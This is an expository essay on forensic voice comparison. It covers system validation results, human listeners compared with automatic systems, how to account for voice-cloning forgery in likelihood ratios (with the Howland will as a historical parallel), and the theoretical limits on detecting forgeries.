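The best-known shared test is forensic_eval_01, whose recordings reproduce the conditions of one real case. The questioned samples are 46-second landline calls with background babble, stored in a compressed format. The reference samples are 126-second interviews in an echoing room with ventilation noise. All the speakers are Australian men. The 61 in the test set provide 111 same-speaker pairs and 9,720 different-speaker pairs. One unusual speaker therefore affects many pairs, so the number of speakers is a better measure of the test's size than the number of pairs.

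Laboratories tested ten systems on these data between 2016 and 2019. Morrison and Enzinger (2019), in *Multi-laboratory evaluation of forensic voice comparison systems*, divided each system's Cllr into discrimination loss and calibration loss. Discrimination loss is the Cllr that would remain if someone who knew the right answers recalibrated the results as well as possible without changing their order. Calibration loss is the rest. Five of the ten systems appear below, and the two losses may not add up exactly to the Cllr because of rounding.

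| System | Cllr | Discrimination loss | Calibration loss | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batvox 3.1 | 0.593 | 0.396 | 0.198 | 12.6% |
| Batvox 4.1 | 0.365 | 0.317 | 0.048 | 9.6% |
| Nuance 11.1 | 0.255 | 0.124 | 0.130 | 3.1% |
| VOCALISE 2019A | 0.246 | 0.189 | 0.057 | 5.3% |
| Phonexia BETA4 | 0.208 | 0.098 | 0.110 | 2.2% |

Nuance 11.1 told speakers apart better than VOCALISE 2019A, with a lower equal error rate, but it ranked slightly lower because its likelihood ratios reflected the strength of the evidence less accurately. Calibration accounted for more than half the loss of the best system, Phonexia BETA4. Morrison and Enzinger attribute miscalibration in the Phonexia systems and in Batvox 3.1 to how their makers designed the score adjustment. Newer technology generally did better, as did systems that the testers had adapted to recordings like those in the case. The ranking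 might differ in another case.

Weber, Enzinger and colleagues (2022), in *Validations of an alpha version of the E^3^ Forensic Speech Science System*, later ran an open-code system, E3FS3, on the same test. Its Cllr of 0.208 equalled the best previous result. The Tippett plot supported ratios into the thousands for the same-speaker proposition and into the tens of thousands against it.

They then validated E3FS3 for an actual case, which involved women speaking Australian English on calls to call centres. They ran high-quality recordings of 233 women through software that imitates the effects of telephone transmission and storage. Recordings of 125 women trained the later stages of the system, and those of the other 108 provided 108 same-speaker and 11,556 different-speaker comparisons. The team had first tried the system on recordings of men, so that they could change it if it performed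 badly without tuning it to the final test.

The amount of speech in the questioned sample mattered most. With 5 seconds, Cllr for the women was between 0.37 and 0.46, depending on the type of telephone coding. With 30 seconds it was between 0.12 and 0.15, and with 90 seconds it was below 0.1. Even the 5-second samples were well calibrated, and in the condition that Weber and colleagues plot, they supported likelihood ratios into the hundreds. With less speech, the evidence was weaker but not misleading, as it should be with a calibrated system.

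### Listeners compared with an automatic system

Judges sometimes ask why they cannot simply listen to the recordings themselves. Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022), in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, tested listeners' judgments on 61 pairs of recordings from forensic_eval_01, 31 of them same-speaker pairs. They cut each recording to about 15 seconds and used an online platform to recruit university graduates who were familiar with Australian English, with North American English or mainly with Spanish. For each pair, a listener entered how many times more likely the voices' properties were under one proposition (same speaker or different speakers) than under the other.

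| Listeners | Number | Cllr of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Australian English | 53 | 30 |
| North American English | 61 | 33 |
| Spanish | 55 | 41 |

E3FS3 had a Cllr of 0.42 on these short clips, and the best listener had 0.51. More than half the listeners did no better than someone who always gave a likelihood ratio of 1. Basu and colleagues then gave another 57 North American listeners the recordings and the system's likelihood ratio for each pair. These listeners did much better than those who had only the recordings, but none had a lower Cllr than the system alone. The best, at 0.43, stayed close to the system's values throughout.

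Much of the listeners' trouble was with calibration. One listener entered 100 almost every time, for whichever proposition seemed right, and had a Cllr of 2.29. Another always entered 2 and had a Cllr of 0.93. The Cllr formula implies that both chose the wrong proposition about a third of the time, so nearly all the difference between their scores came from the strength they claimed. A reviewer suggested calibrating the listeners' answers to make the comparison fairer. Basu and colleagues replied that nobody calibrates judges either, which is a fair answer to the legal question they were studying. But without calibration, their headline figures understate how well people can tell voices apart. The listeners were still worse than the system at discrimination, since the system put 87% of pairs on the right side of 1 and every unaided listener did worse.

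Basu and colleagues conclude that judges should rely exclusively on expert testimony from validated systems. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond their experiment, which used unsupervised online volunteers and a single set of recording conditions. The experiment's results also do not apply to trained examiners. Two earlier studies that they cite found that forensic practitioners performed as well as or better than older automatic systems. Morrison, a co-author, directs a forensic consultancy. Still, the gap between the system and the typical listener is too large for these reservations to explain.

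### The alternatives in the validation data

A calibrated ratio of 1,000 means that scores like the one in the case arise about 1,000 times as often when one person made both recordings as when two people did. Those two people are assumed to be like the speakers in the calibration data. The speakers in forensic_eval_01 are Australian men talking on the telephone and in interviews, and nobody chose or altered their recordings to resemble someone else's. The listening experiment used a synthetic voice only to read instructions that checked whether participants were paying attention.

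The 2021 consensus does not mention imitation or synthetic speech. It mentions deliberate disguise once, in an appendix that lists it with shouting, stress and illness as reasons why a person's speech varies between occasions. Unlike imitation, which makes recordings from two sources more alike, disguise makes two recordings of one person less alike. The general rules still apply to cloning. If the defence says that the recording is a clone, data containing only natural speakers do not represent the alternative, and a practitioner with nothing better should not proceed. But the examiner has to think of cloning unprompted, because the recommendations do not mention it.

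The required checks would not reveal it either. Cllr penalizes accepting clones only if the validation pairs include clones. A good clone might receive a ratio of 1,000, which the examiner would find well within the range for genuine same-speaker pairs on the Tippett plot. When a forger may be involved, the ratio is reliable only if the examiner calculates it with forged samples among the alternatives.

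## The forger as a third explanation of a close match

An examiner can account for forgery by weighing three propositions instead of two: the known person spoke in the questioned recording (*S*), a different person spoke in their natural voice (*D*), or someone made a voice clone of the known person (*F*). An ordinary likelihood ratio compares only *S* with *D*. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) point out that this ratio does not test whether a human produced the speech, and they found that some commercial clones received ratios within the range for genuine recordings.

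### Adding forgery to the denominator

Bayes' rule works for any number of propositions. *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* (Biedermann, Vuille and Taroni, 2012) applies it to a DNA trace that any inhabitant of an island could have left. For each inhabitant, the paper multiplies the probability of a match if that person left the trace by the prior probability that they left it. In its example, everyone except the suspect has the same 1% chance of matching, so all the alternatives can be combined into a single term. This shortcut fails when one alternative is a forger, because a cloned voice is far more likely than a stranger's voice to resemble the known speaker.

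If *e* is the similarity score, the posterior odds that the known person spoke are

*p*(*S* | *e*) / *p*(not *S* | *e*) = *p*(*S*) *p*(*e* | *S*) / [*p*(*D*) *p*(*e* | *D*) + *p*(*F*) *p*(*e* | *F*)].

Let *q* be forgery's share of the alternatives before anyone compares the recordings, which is *p*(*F*) / [*p*(*D*) + *p*(*F*)]. Dividing both sides by the prior odds leaves the likelihood ratio:

LR = *p*(*e* | *S*) / [(1 − *q*) *p*(*e* | *D*) + *q* *p*(*e* | *F*)].

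When *q* is 0, this is the ordinary ratio.

Suppose, with invented figures, that scores for similarity to the reference recordings follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The known speaker's own recordings average 4, clones average 3 and other people's recordings average 0. The questioned recording scores 4. At that score, the curves have heights of 0.399 for *S*, 0.000134 for *D* and 0.242 for *F*. If the known speaker is compared only with other natural speakers, the likelihood ratio is about 2,980.

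In the example of the island with 101 inhabitants, suppose one of the 100 people other than the defendant has cloning software and recordings of the defendant, and would have used them, while the other 99 would have spoken in their own voices. If all 100 are equally likely, *q* is 1%. The denominator becomes 0.99 × 0.000134 + 0.01 × 0.242, or about 0.00255, and the likelihood ratio falls to 156. The term for the possible forger makes up 95% of the denominator.

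The table shows the effect of other values of *q*. The last column keeps the island's prior odds of 1 to 100.

| Forgery's share of the alternatives (*q*) | Likelihood ratio at a score of 4 | Ceiling | Probability that the defendant spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,981 | none | 97% |
| 0.1% | 1,062 | 1,649 | 91% |
| 1% | 156 | 165 | 61% |
| 10% | 16.4 | 16.5 | 14% |
| 100% | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.6% |

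The ceiling comes from leaving out the term for natural speakers. That term can't be negative, so

LR ≤ *p*(*e* | *S*) / [*q* *p*(*e* | *F*)].

Speaker recognition researchers have worked for decades to reduce *p*(*e* | *D*), so that strangers rarely score like the known speaker. With *q* at 10%, a system that never confused two natural speakers would raise the ratio only from 16.4 to 16.5. If clones score exactly as the real speaker does, the ratio cannot exceed 1/*q*, which is 100 when *q* is 1% and 10 when *q* is 10%. An examiner can raise this limit only by measuring something on which clones and the speaker differ, and investigators can raise it only by finding evidence that forgery is less likely.

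The formula is easier to use in another form. Write LR*D* for the ratio of *S* against *D* alone, and LR*F* for the ratio of *S* against *F* alone. Then

1/LR = (1 − *q*)/LR*D* + *q*/LR*F*.

The combined ratio always lies between the two separate ones, and the smaller one mostly determines it unless *q* is tiny. Wang, Kinnunen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting and Improving Scoring Fusion for Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification*, derived an equivalent formula for voice login systems that must reject both strangers and synthetic speech. Many such systems add a speaker score to a score for whether the speech is human. If both scores are log likelihood ratios, adding them multiplies the ratios. In the example that would give about 4,900, which must be wrong because it is higher than either ratio.

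Wang and colleagues give a case in which a rule based on the sum fails. Given all the evidence, a recording has a 30% chance of being the right person, a 65% chance of being someone else and a 5% chance of being synthetic. The rule accepts the recording because 0.30² is greater than 0.65 × 0.05, although there is a 70% chance that the system should have rejected it.

### Keeping the best of a hundred clones

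So far the forger has made only one clone. Cloning software gives a slightly different result each time, so a forger can make many clones and keep the one that sounds most like the target. Suppose the forger makes 100 independent clones, scores each against recordings of the target and keeps only the one with the highest score.

The best of *n* clones scores *s* or less only if all *n* of them do. If Φ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value at or below a certain point, and φ is the height of the curve there, that happens with probability Φ(*s* − 3)*ⁿ*. The height of the curve for the best clone is the rate at which this probability rises:

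*p*(*s* | best of *n*) = *n* φ(*s* − 3) Φ(*s* − 3)*ⁿ*⁻¹.

The median score is 3 for a single clone, 4.5 for the best of 10, about 5.5 for the best of 100, and 6.2 for the best of 1,000. The real speaker's recordings average 4, so after ten attempts the forger usually has a clone that resembles the reference samples more closely than a typical genuine recording does.

Suppose the questioned recording scores 6. The likelihood ratio for the real speaker against other natural speakers is about 8.9 million. The height of the curve at 6 is 100 × 0.00443 × 0.875, or 0.388, for the best of 100 clones and 0.054 for the real speaker. The score therefore favours the selected clone over the speaker by about 7 to 1, but an examiner who considered only *S* and *D* would report overwhelming support for *S*.

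| Score | *S* against *D* | *S* against a single clone | *S* against the best of 100 clones | Combined ratio if *q* is 1% and the forger keeps the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,981 | 1.6 | about 441,000 | about 3,010 |
| 5 | about 163,000 | 4.5 | 0.44 | 44 |
| 6 | about 8.9 million | 12 | 0.14 | 14 |

In the last column, the evidence that the known person spoke gets weaker as the match gets closer. The number in the top row is very large because a forger with 100 clones to choose from would almost never end up with a best score as low as 4. A score of 4 therefore practically rules out that forger, but not one who made a single clone. The ratio depends heavily on how many attempts the forger made, which the examiner seldom knows.

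For scores between about 4.85 and 8, the selected clone explains the match better than the speaker does. About 20% of the speaker's own recordings also score in that range, so a very high score is a reason to consider selection but far from proof of it. The example exaggerates what selection achieves. Clones made with the same software from the same recording share many of their faults, so 100 of them vary less than 100 independent draws would. A forger who chooses by ear may also pick a clone other than the one the examiner's system would rank highest.

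The straight line used in calibration, here ln LR = 4 × score − 8, always rises with the score, so it cannot represent a match that is too good. Adding clones to the calibration data would not fix this if the examiner still fitted a rising line. Where cloning is possible, a likelihood ratio far beyond the validation range may result from a mistake in the analysis or from a forger who kept the best of many attempts.

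### The Howland will

Long before anyone could clone a voice, lawyers argued that a signature could match a genuine one too closely to be authentic. Sylvia Ann Howland died in 1865 and left about two million dollars. Her will put roughly half in trust for her niece, Hetty Robinson. Robinson produced an earlier will that left her everything, with an addendum that revoked all other wills, including later ones. The addendum was in Robinson's handwriting but bore Howland's signature. The Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Nathan Clifford, Robinson v. Mandell (1868)* reports that the executor called chemists, engravers, bankers and handwriting experts, who testified that this signature was identical to the undisputed one on the earlier will and that nobody could repeat a signature so exactly without tracing it.

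The executor also called Benjamin Peirce, a professor of mathematics at Harvard. His son Charles, later a well-known philosopher, had compared the positions of the 30 downstrokes in every pair of 42 genuine signatures. The 861 pairs gave 25,830 comparisons, and the strokes coincided in 5,325 of them, or about one in five. In the disputed pair, all 30 downstrokes coincided. The elder Peirce treated the strokes as independent and testified that such agreement would occur by chance once in 2,666 million million million times, which he called "practically an impossibility". He added that chance agreement was "probably a hundred-fold" less likely because both signatures stood at the same distance from the edge of the page.

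Peirce's figure doesn't follow from his own assumptions. If each of thirty independent strokes has a one-in-five chance of coinciding, all thirty would coincide once in 5³⁰ pairs, which is about 931 million million million. Using Charles's exact fraction, 5,325 out of 25,830, gives about 375 million million million. Peirce's number is about three times the first result and seven times the second.

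The assumption of independence is a much more serious problem. All the strokes in a signature share the same pen, posture, speed and slant. If two signatures agree in their first ten strokes, the writer was probably signing in much the same way both times, so the remaining strokes are more likely to agree as well. Peirce showed that the counts from genuine pairs followed the pattern his model predicted. But while 861 pairs are enough to show how often five, six or ten strokes coincide, they provide almost no evidence about an event that, under the model, should occur less than once in a million million million pairs.

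A small departure from the model can change the answer enormously. Suppose that one genuine pair in 1,000 was signed under nearly identical conditions, such as at one sitting, and that each stroke in such a pair has a 90% chance of coinciding. These pairs would raise the overall rate of coincidence from 20.6% to only 20.7%, and Charles's sample might well contain none of them. But all 30 strokes would coincide in about one genuine pair in 24,000.

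Another problem is that Peirce estimated only *p*(*e* | *S*), the probability of so close a match if Howland had written both signatures. To argue for tracing, one also needs *p*(*e* | *F*), the probability of such a match if somebody traced one from the other. Suppose a tracer would reproduce all 30 positions half the time. If one genuine pair in 24,000 agrees completely, the evidence favours tracing by about 12,000 to 1. But if the court learned that Howland had signed both pages at one sitting under those nearly identical conditions, the probability of complete agreement between genuine signatures would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, and the evidence would favour tracing by only 12 to 1.

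Peirce was probably right about the direction of the evidence, but he greatly misjudged its strength. The court never decided whether the signature was forged, although some accounts say it found that it was. Massachusetts law barred Robinson from testifying about an agreement with someone who had died, and Justice Clifford dismissed the case because the rest of the evidence could not establish the agreement. The Federal Judicial Center records that Clifford expressly declined to rule on the questions about the signature.

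### Who should set the share of forgery

Nobody in the Howland case suggested that a different woman had innocently signed the same name, so the only alternative to a genuine signature was forgery, and *q* was 1. Signature examiners still work this way. Marquis, Hicks and Mazzella (2021) assess a disputed signature under two propositions, that Mr Jones wrote it or that an unknown person simulated it. *How to answer the question of error* (2017) uses the same pair for another case. The circumstances there gave no reason to consider that Mr Jones had disguised his own signature, so the paper leaves that possibility out.

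In ordinary speaker comparison, by contrast, *q* is 0. This difference between the two fields used to be reasonable. People who sign someone else's name are usually trying to imitate that person's signature, while people who make a telephone call usually aren't imitating anyone. Chance resemblance between signatures is also rare. Twibell and Zientek (1995), in *On Coincidentally Matching Signatures*, asked 130 people to write three signatures each in the name "John P. Smith", with no instructions about style. Of the 8,385 pairs of writers, only one had closely similar signatures, and those differed in the shapes of the letters. Twibell and Zientek concluded that two similar signatures probably come from one writer or from a simulation. Three signatures per person are too few to show how much each writer varies, but the experiment supports leaving *D* out for signatures. There is no longer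 a comparable reason to leave *F* out for voices.

Once both alternatives are possible, each one needs a weight. Like the prior odds, *q* is for the court to decide, because it expresses how probable forgery is compared with an innocent mix-up of voices. But the scientist cannot calculate a single combined ratio without it. Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* that with several propositions the result is a ratio of weighted likelihoods rather than a simple likelihood ratio, and those weights are prior probabilities.

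They also describe a doping case in which a scientist supplied such probabilities. The DNA in a urine sample differed from the athlete's but shared much with it. The scientist found the results about a billion times more probable if the athlete's sister had provided the urine than if an unrelated person had, and reported a 99.9999999% probability that it was the sister's. The athlete's lawyer replied that the athlete did not have a sister, although she did have a half-sister. A voice examiner who chooses *q* is similarly guessing at the facts of the case, such as whether anyone had recordings of the defendant, suitable software and a motive. An examiner who ignores cloning is guessing too, because leaving *F* out is the same as setting *q* to 0, and then no evidence could raise the probability of forgery.

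Courts rarely tell the examiner which alternatives to consider. Hughes and Rhodes (2018), in *Questions, propositions and assessing different levels of evidence*, report that in their UK casework the defence provided a well-formed proposition in fewer than 5% of criminal cases. Those propositions usually came close to the trial, but examiners normally write their reports six weeks to 18 months before it. The examiner therefore has to formulate the alternative. Hughes and Rhodes say the report must state the assumptions behind it, because police, prosecutors and defence lawyers all act on the report, and the examiner is often not in court to explain it.

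The examiner should report LR*D* and LR*F* separately and leave *q* to the court. In the running example, the examiner would say that the score is about 3,000 times more probable if the defendant spoke than if another person did, but less than twice as probable as it would be if someone had cloned the defendant's voice. A short table could show the combined ratio for several values of *q*. Wang and colleagues could not separate the share of synthetic speech from the combined score either, and they chose it by trying different values on development recordings. An engineer can do that for a login system that handles thousands of calls, but a court has no comparable set of cases with known answers.

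Hughes and Rhodes would probably object to reporting two ratios. They argue that jurors and lawyers already struggle with one, and that an expert who offers different conclusions for different propositions might seem to be coaching the defence. Their concern about confusion is justified, but they were discussing one ratio for a speaker's accent and another for individual features. An examiner can combine those without usurping the court's role, but can't do the same with LR*D* and LR*F*. If the examiner reports only LR*D*, a juror will naturally take it as the strength of the case that the defendant spoke, and the examiner would not be coaching the defence by correcting that impression.

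LR*F* is difficult to estimate in practice, though, because the examiner needs clones made with software that a forger might have used. An examiner who lacks them should say that the comparison gives no information about cloning.

The defence's position sometimes makes the choice of ratio easy. Hicks and colleagues discuss a gun found in a suspect's car. If the suspect does not dispute that the DNA on the gun is theirs, a ratio for whose DNA it is has no relevance, because the court needs to know how the DNA got there. Likewise, a defendant who says that a recording is a clone of their voice has accepted the resemblance. Only LR*F* bears on that dispute, because nobody is proposing that the speaker was a stranger with a similar voice.

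### Claims of forgery without evidence

If adding *F* can reduce a ratio from 2,981 to 156, defendants might seem able to weaken any recording just by alleging forgery. Cloning is now cheap enough that the allegation is never absurd. Voice evidence could then lose most of its value in every case, including the great majority in which nobody cloned a voice.

But an allegation of forgery hardly changes *q*, because a guilty defendant can call a recording fake as easily as an innocent defendant can, and people sometimes do call genuine recordings fake. Information that would be surprising if nobody had forged the recording should raise *q*. Once police in the Pikesville case learned of Darien's motive and cloning subscription, *q* was close to 1, and even a perfect match would have been weak evidence that Eiswert had spoken.

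Hicks and colleagues say something similar about propositions in general. They want a scientist to include every relevant proposition, but consider it neither feasible nor desirable to cover everything that could conceivably have happened. The propositions should rest on information about the case, and a court should be able to give reasons for finding them more or less credible. Hughes and Rhodes mention defences that no examiner can test, such as the claim that the caller was a named person of whom no recording exists, or who does not exist. A defence that blames an unnamed forger, with no known access to the defendant's voice and no apparent reason to copy it, is not much better.

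The formula also shows how much a small chance of forgery matters. In the example, if *q* is one in 100,000, the ratio at a score of 4 falls only from 2,981 to about 2,930. The ratio roughly halves when *q* reaches LR*F*/LR*D*, which here is about one in 1,800. A court that thinks forgery is much rarer than one in 1,800 among the alternatives can safely use the ordinary ratio.

The objection has more force against very large ratios. At a score of 6, with a forger who makes only one clone, LR*D* is 8.9 million and LR*F* is about 12, so the ratio halves when *q* is only about one in 730,000. A court could accept 8.9 million at face value only if it believed forgery was rarer still, and nobody has data that could support that belief. Even an unsupported claim of forgery can therefore greatly reduce a ratio in the millions. Most of that reduction is justified, because the ratio was that high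 only on the assumption that forgery was practically impossible. If *q* is one in 100,000, the ratio at a score of 6 is still about 1.1 million, so the voice remains very strong evidence against a defendant who offers no reason to suspect a clone.

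## How well any test can do against a forger who knows the test

In the earlier example, a score of 4 gave a likelihood ratio of only 1.65 for the real speaker against a clone, because clones and genuine recordings had similar scores. An examiner might do better by measuring something other than similarity, but the overlap between genuine and forged samples limits how well any measurement can distinguish them.

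### Total variation distance

Statisticians often measure this overlap by total variation distance (TV). Any event that can be checked in a recording, such as a score above 3.5, has a probability for genuine recordings and a probability for forged ones. TV is the largest gap between these two probabilities across all such events. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no recording could come from both. In the example, where the speaker's scores average 4 and the clones' average 3, the gap is largest for a score above 3.5, which has a probability of 69% for the speaker and 31% for a clone, so TV is 0.38.

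A test that labels some recordings fake is also checking for an event, so its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. If half the recordings are fake, its error rate is at least ½(1 − TV), which is 31% in the example.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a bound on a detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine sample:

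AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most fakes a test can catch with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.38 (the example) | 0.81 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Even the best test may fall short of the bound, and in the example its AUROC is 0.76. Sadasivan and colleagues were writing about text, but they point out that the result holds for any two distributions, including one person's writing and the output of a model trained to mimic it. It therefore also applies to a voice and its clone.

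### Small differences over many samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but object that it describes a test with only one sample. Someone checking whether a bot runs a social media account can collect hundreds of its posts. Each post may be very weak evidence, but the TV between a human's collection of posts and a bot's approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows. The number of samples needed is proportional to the inverse square of the single-sample TV, so halving that TV quadruples the number.

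Suppose genuine and forged samples are equally common, and a measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both, with averages 0.2 apart. With one sample, the best test puts its threshold halfway between the averages and is wrong 46% of the time. The average of *n* independent samples has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, so the error rate is Φ(−0.1√*n*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

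| Samples | Error if samples are independent | Error if any two samples have a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 100 | 16% | 38% |
| 400 | 2% | 38% |

The last column shows how much the argument depends on the samples being independent. If they share some of their random variation, averaging can't remove the shared part. With a correlation of 0.1, an unlimited number of samples gives no more information than ten independent ones.

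Chakraborty and colleagues prove a version of the result for dependent samples, but it requires more samples and assumes that they fall into independent groups, such as passages on different topics. A questioned recording is more like a single group. A 46-second call contains about 4,600 overlapping slices, but they all share one microphone, one room and one speaker's mood, or one run of the cloning software.

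Their experiments support the general trend. When they gave a simple word-frequency classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 73% to 97%. But if the classifier's scores followed bell curves with equal spread, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC to only about 81%, so something besides the extra passage may have contributed.

### A forger who can change a sample only so much

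The TV bound assumes the forger's distribution is fixed, but a forger who knows the test can adapt to it. Researchers model this as a game in which each side chooses its best strategy against the other. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) studies a defender who must decide whether a sequence of symbols came from a particular source, such as a certain camera. The forger starts with a sequence from another source and can alter it by no more than a set amount per symbol. The defender may use only the frequency of each symbol, and the false-alarm rate must fall exponentially as the sequence gets longer.

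In the simplest version, both sides know the genuine frequencies exactly. The defender accepts a sequence if its frequencies are close enough to the genuine ones. Barni and Tondi measure closeness with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of frequencies agree and grows as they differ more. For long sequences, this is the defender's best test whatever the forger does, so the defender loses nothing by publishing it. The forger's best reply is to move the frequencies as close to the genuine ones as the limit on changes allows.

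Suppose the genuine source produces zeros and ones equally often, while the forger's source produces ones only 30% of the time. If the forger may change one symbol in five, they can turn enough zeros into ones to reach 50%, and the frequencies no longer distinguish the two sources. If they may change only one in ten, they can reach only 40%, and a strict enough test will detect the forgery once the sequence is long. Barni and Tondi use the term "indistinguishability region" for the set of sources that a forger can disguise.

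In practice, the defender knows the genuine source only through reference samples, so a mismatch may arise because the references are unrepresentative. The best test therefore pools the questioned and reference sequences and measures how far each lies from the pooled frequencies. The table applies the formula to a forged sequence with 40% ones and references with 50%. The defender can reject the forgery only if the discrepancy exceeds the tolerance that the false-alarm limit requires.

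| Length of references compared with questioned sequence | Discrepancy (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|
| Genuine frequencies known exactly | 0.029 |
| Ten times as long | 0.026 |
| Equally long | 0.015 |
| One tenth as long | 0.003 |

Barni and Tondi prove that the indistinguishability region is larger when the defender has to rely on references about as long as the questioned sequence, which favours the forger. They also prove that the region is the same whether the forger has the defender's own references or an independent set, so keeping the references secret doesn't help the defender when all the sequences are long. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (2017) extends the game to a forger who can also tamper with the references.

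The limit on changes makes sense for someone who retouches a photograph and wants to keep it recognisable. It fits voice cloning badly, because cloning software generates new sound that doesn't have to stay close to any earlier recording.

### A forger with a few leaked samples

*Optimal Strategies Against Generative Attacks* (Mor, Peterfreund and colleagues, 2020) removes that limit and restricts only what the forger knows. An authenticator holds *k* reference samples of a person and demands *n* new ones from anyone who claims to be that person. The forger has *m* leaked samples. Half the claimants are genuine, and the authenticator tries to classify as many as possible correctly.

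If *n* is no larger than *m*, the forger can submit leaked samples. These are genuine samples of the person, so no test can do better than 50%, however many references the authenticator has.

If *n* is larger than *m*, the forger has to invent something. Mor and colleagues solve this case exactly for samples that follow a bell curve in *d* dimensions, where both sides know the spread but not the person's average. The forger can draw *n* random samples and then shift them all so that their average exactly equals the average of the leaked samples. This works better than the obvious attack, which is to draw new samples from a bell curve centred on the leaked average. The authenticator's best test compares the average of the new samples with the average of the references.

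The forger is at a disadvantage because an average of *m* leaked samples estimates the person's true average less accurately than an average of *n* genuine ones. In each dimension, if a single sample has variance 1, the difference between the new average and the reference average has variance 1/*n* + 1/*k* for the real person and 1/*m* + 1/*k* for the forger. The table gives the authenticator's accuracy under this model with ten dimensions.

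| Leaked samples (*m*) | References (*k*) | Samples demanded (*n*) | Authenticator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 62% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 74% |
| 5 | 500 | 50 | 99% |
| 20 | 5 | 50 | 56% |

For a given number of dimensions, the accuracy depends only on the ratios *m*/*n* and *m*/*k*. In the last row, the forger has four times as many samples as the authenticator but does slightly worse than a perfect impostor. Extra dimensions help the authenticator. With one leaked sample, five references and five samples demanded, accuracy is 63% in one dimension and 88% in ten.

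Mor and colleagues then trained neural networks as forger and authenticator, using photographs of faces. As before, the forger saw one leaked image and had to submit five, which the authenticator checked against five reference images. They compared their authenticator with ArcFace, a leading face-verification system at the time. When the impostor submitted real photographs of somebody else, ArcFace was right 99.8% of the time and their authenticator 90%. Against the trained forger, ArcFace was nearly useless, with an accuracy of 53%, while their authenticator was right 82% of the time. Training against forgeries made their authenticator somewhat less accurate when the impostor used real photographs.

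The model assumes independent samples, and Mor and colleagues left fake audio and video for future work. The replay result is too pessimistic for many disputes about recordings, because a forger usually wants to make the target appear to say something new and may have no recording of those words. Assuming that the tester chooses *n* is reasonable when a bank can ask a caller to keep talking, but too optimistic when a forger posts a clip online and decides its length.

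### What a secret key changes

In Mor's game, the outcome depends on how many samples of the person each side has. Cryptographers avoid this contest by giving the sender and receiver a secret. Simmons (1985), in *Authentication Theory/Coding Theory*, assumes the opponent knows the whole system. An opponent who also knew which messages the receiver would accept could send one of them, so the sender and receiver secretly choose one of many encoding rules.

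A simple code from Johansson, in *Lecture 15*, a set of university slides on authentication codes, shows how this works. The secret key consists of two numbers, *e*₁ and *e*₂. To send a message *s*, the sender attaches a tag

*z* = *e*₁ + *s* × *e*₂.

Suppose all the numbers run from 0 to 100 and the arithmetic starts again at 0 after 100. If the key is 17 and 40, message 3 gets the tag 17 + 3 × 40 = 137, which becomes 36. An opponent who intercepts this message and wants to replace it with message 4 needs the tag 36 + *e*₂. To the opponent, every value of *e*₂ from 0 to 100 is still equally likely, so they have one chance in 101 of getting the tag right.

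A genuine message always has the correct tag, so a correct tag gives a likelihood ratio of 101 for the sender against a forger. With a 128-bit tag and a 256-bit key, the ratio would be about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a forger could not reduce it with any amount of computing power. *Authentication theory and hypothesis testing* (Maurer, 2000) treats all message authentication as a test between two hypotheses about who produced a message, and derives lower bounds on the opponent's chance of success. These hypotheses correspond to *S* and *F* in speaker comparison.

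The protection is limited. Johansson gives a theorem that if there are *K* possible keys, the opponent's best chance of success is at least 1/√*K*. The example has 10,201 keys and exactly reaches that limit. Each key is also good for only one message, because an opponent who sees two different messages with their tags can work out both numbers in the key. Lai (2009), in *Authentication Over Noisy Channels*, describes the underlying conflict. A message has to contain information about the key to convince the receiver, but this reduces the opponent's uncertainty about the key. The same problem is worse for a voice, because every recording that could serve as a reference also helps a forger copy the voice, and the speaker can't replace their voice as they could a key.

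### Must detection eventually fail?

Some researchers argue that better software will eventually make forgeries undetectable. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) makes the case for text. As the output of language models approaches human writing, TV approaches 0 and the lowest possible error rate approaches 50%, so the paper calls detection a "transient phenomenon". The full argument needs three premises:

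1. The distribution of forged samples converges on the distribution of genuine ones.
2. The test has only a limited amount of data.
3. The tester knows nothing that the forger lacks.

If all three are true, the conclusion follows.

*The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) proves that if genuine and forged samples have the same distribution, no test can beat always guessing whichever class is more common. It also notes that some test has an advantage as long as the distributions differ. Steady improvement in forgeries therefore doesn't show that they will become undetectable, because the distance between the distributions could shrink for years and then level off well above 0.

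Sadasivan and colleagues found some evidence of convergence in GPT-2, an early language model. They compared text from four sizes of the model with the kind of web text it had learned from, and the estimated TV was lower for larger models. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups and counted only sequences of groups. Merging words can hide a difference between two distributions but can't create one, so the result shows that coarse patterns were converging, though the full distance may have remained large. *Uncertainty in Authorship* cites research on structural limits that stop language models from capturing human text completely, but it predicts that further improvements will keep narrowing the gap.

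A forger who knows the test only has to match what it measures, which takes much less than full convergence. In the earlier example, a forger who kept the best of 100 clones often got a suspiciously high score. A more careful forger could pick a target score at random from the real speaker's distribution, then keep the clone whose score came closest. The best of 100 clones would reach the target about 92% of the time. An examiner who measured only this score would see almost nothing unusual, although the clones might differ from real speech in many other ways.

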